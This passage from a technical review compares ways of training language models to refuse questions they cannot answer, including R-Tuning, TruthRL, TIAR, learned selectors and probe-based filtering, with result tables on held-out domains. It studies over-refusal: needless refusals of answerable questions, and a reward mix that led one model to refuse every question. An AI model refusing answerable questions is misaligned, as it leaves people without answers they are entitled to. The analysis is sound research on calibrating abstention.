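*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* compares R-Tuning with in-context fine-tuning, which includes passages in the training prompts. Before any refusal training, models given retrieved passages refused too often. R-Tuning made this worse, while in-context fine-tuning reduced it. These results are consistent with R-Tuning teaching a model to refuse certain questions regardless of the rest of the prompt. The study also found that better refusal could reduce answer quality, so in-context fine-tuning still involves a trade-off.

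R-Tuning doesn't have to cause over-refusal when documents are present, though. The supervised baseline that Wei and colleagues trained for TruthRL gives one test on newer models by a different group. It trained on CRAG, so taking CRAG out of their four-dataset averages leaves three held-out datasets:

| Model and setting | Prompting, correct / wrong | R-Tuning, correct / wrong | THS |
|---|---|---|---|
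| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no documents | 20.1 / 65.8 | 8.2 / 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, documents | 35.1 / 49.2 | 34.1 / 35.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no documents | 29.4 / 56.0 | 17.9 / 31.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, documents | 34.0 / 57.6 | 37.3 / 54.0 | 5.5 |

With documents, correct answers barely fell for Qwen and rose for Llama, probably in part because this baseline assigned refusals only to questions the model never got right in sampling. Without documents, both models lost more than a third of their correct answers, and Llama's refusals were hardly better than random. So the weak transfer on open questions isn't limited to Llama 2 and Llama 3 or to one research group.

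## Transfer to held-out domains: training objective, breadth of data and alternatives

On open questions, supervised refusal training often did no better in a held-out domain than a prompt that permits refusal. Preference training and reinforcement learning might transfer better, because they compare different responses to the same question. A fair comparison would use the same model, training questions and test for every method, but only a few studies come close.

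### The same training questions with different objectives

Wei and colleagues' results allow one such comparison, because they trained both of their baselines, R-Tuning and RLKF, on CRAG. The table adds RLKF to the earlier R-Tuning results on the three held-out question sets:

| Model and setting | R-Tuning, correct / wrong | RLKF, correct / wrong | R-Tuning THS | RLKF THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
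| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no documents | 8.2 / 7.8 | 14.6 / 42.8 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, documents | 34.1 / 35.8 | 26.0 / 17.6 | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no documents | 17.9 / 31.5 | 22.5 / 35.3 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, documents | 37.3 / 54.0 | 32.8 / 37.0 | 5.5 | 11.0 |

RLKF has the higher THS in three of the four settings, and the order is the same with a fixed penalty of one point per wrong answer. With documents, RLKF kept about 70% of its THS on CRAG. Besides the difference in objective, the two baselines labelled questions differently, which could explain much of the gap.

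Pan and colleagues compared more methods, training each one on CRAG, with the same 656 questions for TIAR and TruthRL, and testing them all on AbstentionBench. This transfer is demanding because the CRAG questions have answers that the model may be unable to give, while many AbstentionBench questions have no single right answer.

The next table compares R-Tuning with TIAR on the six sets the paper reports in detail, one for each AbstentionBench category. Each cell gives recall / precision / F1. Recall is the share of questions that should be refused that the model did refuse, precision is the share of refusals that were justified, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

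| Test set and reason to refuse | Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns: nobody knows | 95.7 / 88.0 / 91.7 | 100 / 95.8 / 97.9 | 100 / 69.7 / 82.1 | 100 / 65.7 / 79.3 |
| BBQ: the passage leaves it open | 90.6 / 75.5 / 82.4 | 92.4 / 77.9 / 84.6 | 85.6 / 97.6 / 91.2 | 85.3 / 98.1 / 91.2 |
| FreshQA: the facts may have changed | 66.1 / 74.1 / 69.9 | 75.1 / 73.9 / 74.5 | 84.2 / 78.4 / 81.2 | 81.4 / 79.6 / 80.4 |
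| UMWP: a mathematics problem lacks information | 60.7 / 99.1 / 75.3 | 63.8 / 99.1 / 77.6 | 97.8 / 87.6 / 92.4 | 97.6 / 90.7 / 94.0 |
| QAQA: false premise | 45.6 / 72.6 / 56.0 | 46.7 / 77.3 / 58.2 | 90.2 / 71.8 / 79.9 | 89.5 / 71.8 / 79.7 |
| KUQ: matter of opinion | 67.7 / 84.1 / 75.0 | 69.7 / 83.9 / 76.2 | 91.7 / 82.8 / 87.0 | 90.8 / 83.8 / 87.2 |

FreshQA is the closest to the training data, CRAG, because both contain questions about facts about the world. QAQA's questions are also factual, but they contain false assumptions. The other four sets have little in common with CRAG.

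With Llama, TIAR has a higher F1 than R-Tuning on every set. Among the sets resembling CRAG, the largest gain is on FreshQA, where recall rose by nine points and precision stayed level. Justified and needless refusals must therefore both have risen by about 14%, so the model mostly just refused more often. On BBQ and QAQA, TIAR made more justified refusals and fewer needless ones. With Qwen, R-Tuning has the higher F1 on three sets and TIAR on two, and they tie on one.

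The other methods can be compared by their average F1 over the six sets. Rejection fine-tuning is supervised training on the model's own correct answers.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 75.1 | 85.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 76.4 | 85.3 |
| TruthRL | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| TIAR | 78.2 | 85.3 |

The choice of objective makes little difference here. For Llama, a supervised method matches TruthRL, and for Qwen, R-Tuning is within half a point of the best. Pan and colleagues give no scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell from the table whether any of the training improved refusal on these sets. The models may have had most of this ability before training.

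Pan and colleagues claim the best F1 for TIAR in five of six categories, but that count combines the two models and includes ties. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the benchmark's 31 datasets, about what chance would produce. Some of the datasets are also tiny. The percentages for Known Unknowns are consistent with 23 answerable and 23 unanswerable questions. If so, TIAR's lead over TruthRL with Llama comes from one fewer needless refusal.

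Another problem is that each method was trained only once. With Llama, accuracy on FreshQA was 54% when $\lambda$, the strength of TIAR's correction, was 0 (which gives TruthRL), 37% at 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small correction destabilizes training, but the low score could also be ordinary variation between runs, since scores were normal with no correction and with larger ones. If so, that variation is much larger than the differences between methods.

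The paper's accuracy figures don't rule out over-refusal. On Known Unknowns, TIAR with Qwen seems to have refused 12 of the 23 answerable questions, yet its reported accuracy is 100%. Pan and colleagues attribute DPO's 69.6% accuracy with Llama on this set to over-refusal, but DPO and R-Tuning each made three needless refusals, and R-Tuning scored 91.3%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, both assigned the rewards in training and graded the test responses, which may favour TruthRL and TIAR over methods that never trained on its judgements.

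### From temporal questions to other tasks

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of questions about who or what held some role at a given time. Each question comes with a passage to read, and some questions have no answer. For example, the question of who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967 has no answer because she divorced in 1965. TimeQA has an Easy part, where the dates in questions tend to match those in the passage, and a Hard part with vaguer references such as "early 1980s".

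The supervised models learned to give the answer or "No Answer". The reinforcement-learning model was trained first on step-by-step reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, then with GRPO. The reward was 1 for refusing an unanswerable question and up to 2 for a correct answer, based on exact match and word overlap. It was 0 for refusing an answerable question or trying to answer an unanswerable one. Any response could also earn a small bonus for the right format.

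This reward can make answering everything or refusing everything attractive, depending on the mix of questions. If a share $q$ of the questions is unanswerable and the model earns $s$ on average for attempting the others, answering everything beats refusing everything when

$$s > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

In TimeQA-Easy, 12.4% of the questions are unanswerable, an average of 0.14 for every answerable question. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, an average of one for every answerable question, the model refused every question. With the original mix, it rarely refused.

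The table shows the results on three other datasets. Each cell gives the number of justified refusals, then the number of needless ones. In this experiment, HellaSwag and MMLU, which are multiple-choice tests, have 240 unanswerable questions each, and SQuAD, a reading test, has 1,531.

| Version | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 36 / 267 | 18 / 103 | 1,266 / 1,047 |
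| 1.5B, supervised on Easy | 43 / 161 | 28 / 133 | 1,052 / 665 |
| 1.5B, supervised on Hard | 20 / 136 | 16 / 119 | 889 / 578 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on Easy | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 11 / 4 |
| 7B, untrained | 7 / 44 | 17 / 60 | 193 / 19 |
| 7B, supervised on Easy | 33 / 134 | 42 / 92 | 1,062 / 330 |
| 7B, supervised on Hard | 8 / 51 | 18 / 31 | 1,031 / 359 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that refusal is difficult to generalize to other domains, which is a fair reading of the multiple-choice results. Even the best supervised model refused fewer than one in five unanswerable questions in that setting, and most of its refusals were unnecessary.

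On SQuAD, however, supervised training on Easy raised the 7B model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 13% to 69%. The trained model refused at most 32% of the answerable questions, so it had learned something useful. This upper bound assumes 1,047 answerable questions, and the test contains at least that many because the untrained 1.5B model needlessly refused 1,047. The training probably carried over because SQuAD also requires checking whether a passage contains the answer. The paper describes justified refusals as rising consistently for both model sizes after training on Easy, but on SQuAD they fell for the 1.5B model, though its needless refusals fell by more.

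The reinforcement-learning model almost stopped refusing on all three datasets. This looks like a real failure to transfer, because in its own domain, on TimeQA-Easy, it had made more justified refusals than the supervised model. A second version, trained on TimeQA-Hard, also refused almost nothing elsewhere, but it had already avoided refusing on TimeQA-Hard, so it had not learned to refuse in the first place.

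This is some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning transfers better, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model also had the reasoning stage, more passes over the data and a reward that favours answering. Testing a model with only the reasoning stage on the same three datasets would help to separate these effects. Zhou and colleagues report that reinforcement learning failed without the reasoning stage.

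### Does training on more datasets help?

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that refusal is a "meta-skill", an ability that applies across tasks and that training on several tasks strengthens. They used R-Tuning to train a model on a mixture of ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several documents), and WiCE and FEVER (tests of whether evidence supports a claim). They then tested it on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which was held out of training, and compared it with a model that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same five datasets.

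| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, average precision | R-Tuning, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 72.11 | 73.85 |
| LLaMA-7B | 76.22 | 77.17 |
| LLaMA-13B | 75.73 | 80.36 |

R-Tuning scores higher at every size, though by less than two points for the smaller models. But both models trained on all five datasets, so the table shows the effect of the certainty phrases, not of broader training data. Measuring the effect of breadth would require training a model on one dataset and testing it on HaluEval, which the paper doesn't do. HaluEval is also not very far from the training data, because its question-answering part is built from HotpotQA.

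The scores on the five training datasets don't clearly show whether mixing datasets helps. On ParaRel, the 13B model trained on the mixture scored 77.69, compared with 94.44 for the model trained on ParaRel alone. On MMLU, it scored 73.81, compared with 68.87 for the model trained on MMLU alone. If the test questions were the same, mixing raised the MMLU score but lowered the ParaRel score substantially. The questions may have differed, though, because the mixture model's ParaRel score is much closer to the 77.30 that the ParaRel-only model scored on unseen subjects.

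Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on three sets of questions that nobody can answer, such as questions that contradict common sense or ask about invented concepts. The 13B model refused between 95.9% and 98.2% of them, compared with between 2.4% and 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that called itself unsure about everything would have scored 100%. One of the three sources, SelfAware, includes answerable questions, and using them would have made the result much more informative.

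Later results don't support the strong claim that refusal is independent of the task. Yang and colleagues' models learned to refuse on TriviaQA, but this hardly carried over to MMLU. Zhou and colleagues' 7B model carried refusal from one reading task to another but hardly at all to multiple choice. If the strong claim were true, a change of answer format shouldn't matter so much. The results better fit a weaker claim that refusal transfers when the new questions look similar to the training questions and the model can recognize a missing answer in the same way.

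A broader training mix could still help by exposing the model to more formats. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varies the number of training domains while keeping the number of examples fixed. Such a study could train one model on 10,000 questions from a single dataset and another on 2,000 from each of five, then test both on a format neither has seen. Without the fixed total, any gain might come from more data rather than more domains.

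### Leaving the decision to a separate selector

A developer can also leave the model's refusal behaviour untrained and use a separate component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Each test states a confidence threshold $\tau$. A correct answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong answer scores $-\tau$ and a refusal scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the chance of being right exceeds $\tau$.

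The selector begins with an unchanged copy of Qwen3-14B, which gives four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA training questions. A program marks each answer by exact match. A LoRA adapter then learns to judge from the question and answer alone whether the answer is right. Its raw score, $z$, is the gap between the model's scores for the words "True" and "False", before the model converts them into probabilities. A simple formula turns this into an estimated chance of being right:

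$$\hat p = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and the researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on 500 further TriviaQA questions. The system shows the answer if $\hat p > \tau$ and refuses otherwise. The baseline filter works the same way but uses the original model's judgement of its answer, without the trained adapter.

The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. "Answered" is a percentage of all questions, "wrong" is a percentage of the answers given, and "score" is points per 100 questions. The reinforcement-learning row shows the best of four versions.

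| Method | TriviaQA answered | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA score | NQ answered | NQ wrong | NQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the threshold | 79.4 | 42.9 | −14.12 | 57.1 | 74.1 | −27.86 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6 | 22.1 | 0.91 | 10.0 | 48.5 | −2.25 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2 | 23.0 | 2.42 | 10.7 | 63.6 | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | 4.25 | 9.5 | 43.0 | −1.20 |
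| Refusing everything | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Nearly all of the increase in questions answered came at the 0.85 threshold, where the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and the filter showed only two answers in 2,000. At 0.65, both answered about 40%, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. The gain held in all three training runs. Fitting a new formula to the original model's score with the same 8,000 graded answers gave no improvement, so the adapter must have learned to use information that this score leaves out.

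Terven and colleagues tested four versions of reinforcement learning and found no consistent gain from their changes. They tried comparing eight sampled responses instead of four, training on each question at several thresholds, and making the reward depend on the stated threshold. The last change raised the TriviaQA score by 5.1 and 7.5 points in two runs and lowered it by 1.9 in the third. All four versions, however, scored far above the untrained model, largely because they refused much more often.

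Changing the threshold also had little effect on the reinforcement-learning models. When it rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that the best version answered fell by only two points, while the selector's share halved. However, the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning models from only 504, so a better training setup might narrow the gap. The selector was still faster to train, taking about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours.

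The selector didn't solve the transfer problem. On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, it beat the filter on average but scored below a system that refuses every question. Its answers were right 54% of the time at a threshold of 0.65 and 66% of the time at 0.85, well below the accuracy required at each threshold. It also did only slightly better than the best reinforcement-learning version, which answered almost the same share of questions. Each system answered an average of about 50 of the 500 test questions per run, too few for a five-point difference in error rate to be reliable.

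The selector's ranking of answers transferred better than its probabilities. On NQ-Open, the selector had an AUROC of 78.7, compared with 64.8 for the original model. A developer with some graded questions from the new domain could refit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without retraining anything, though the domain would then no longer be fully held out.

Some of the NQ-Open deficit comes from grading. In a sample of 150 responses, a reviewer working with labels suggested by ChatGPT found that exact matching had marked 40 correct responses as wrong. Correcting the sampled responses brought the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.40, close enough to zero that its true value could be positive. The sample was deliberately chosen to cover different kinds of case, so it can't be used to estimate the overall rate of grading errors. The study also covers only one model and short questions in English.

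### Training for accuracy, then filtering

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attributed TruthRL's advantage over a filtered starting model to its better answers. They build on this finding in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* with TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). TAPS first trains the model to answer correctly, using GRPO and the binary reward that Wei and colleagues compared with TruthRL's. It then adds a confidence estimate and withholds the least certain answers.

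A logistic-regression probe on the hidden state at the end of each response did best overall among the several estimates they tested. The next table compares TAPS with three trained methods when all four answer the same share of questions. It gives the percentage of answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions.

| Trained method | Its own error rate | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
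|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 24.77 | 20.86 |
| TruthRL, refusal reward of 0 | 26.93 | 31.46 | 26.04 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 26.14 | 22.55 |

A probe on the starting model, before any accuracy training, outperforms both R-Tuning and UCPO, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they teach a model what it doesn't know. TruthRL performs much closer to TAPS, which won 17 of 27 comparisons across three values of the refusal reward, with an average advantage of 1.5 points. That advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS made 5.1 points fewer errors. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAPS made 0.3 points more errors on average.

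With Llama, accuracy training often made token probabilities, the model's own judgement and agreement between samples worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The probe declined less because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who keeps an old filter after updating the model could lose some of the benefit.

These experiments did not directly test transfer to held-out domains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, fitted the probe on questions from that dataset and tested on other questions from the same dataset. A probe could fail on new subjects as a trained refusal does, and Terven and colleagues' results on NQ-Open suggest that its cut-off probably would. TAPS has the advantage in a new domain that a developer can replace the probe or move the cut-off without retraining the model.

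A practical advantage of trained refusal is that it needs no separate component when the model answers. How much computation this saves depends on the alternative. Semantic entropy required ten extra responses per question in these experiments, and Terven and colleagues' selector has to process each question and answer again. A probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the hidden state, so trained refusal saves little over a probe for a developer who runs the whole system.

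The case for trained refusal is stronger when other people run the model. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the refusals, whereas a filter is easy to leave out. Customers who use a model through an API usually can't read its hidden states to build their own filter. A trained model can also refuse before writing a full answer, or explain what is missing from the question, as Abstain-R1 learned to do. Adding a filter to such a model can make it more cautious but can't recover an answer the model declined to give.
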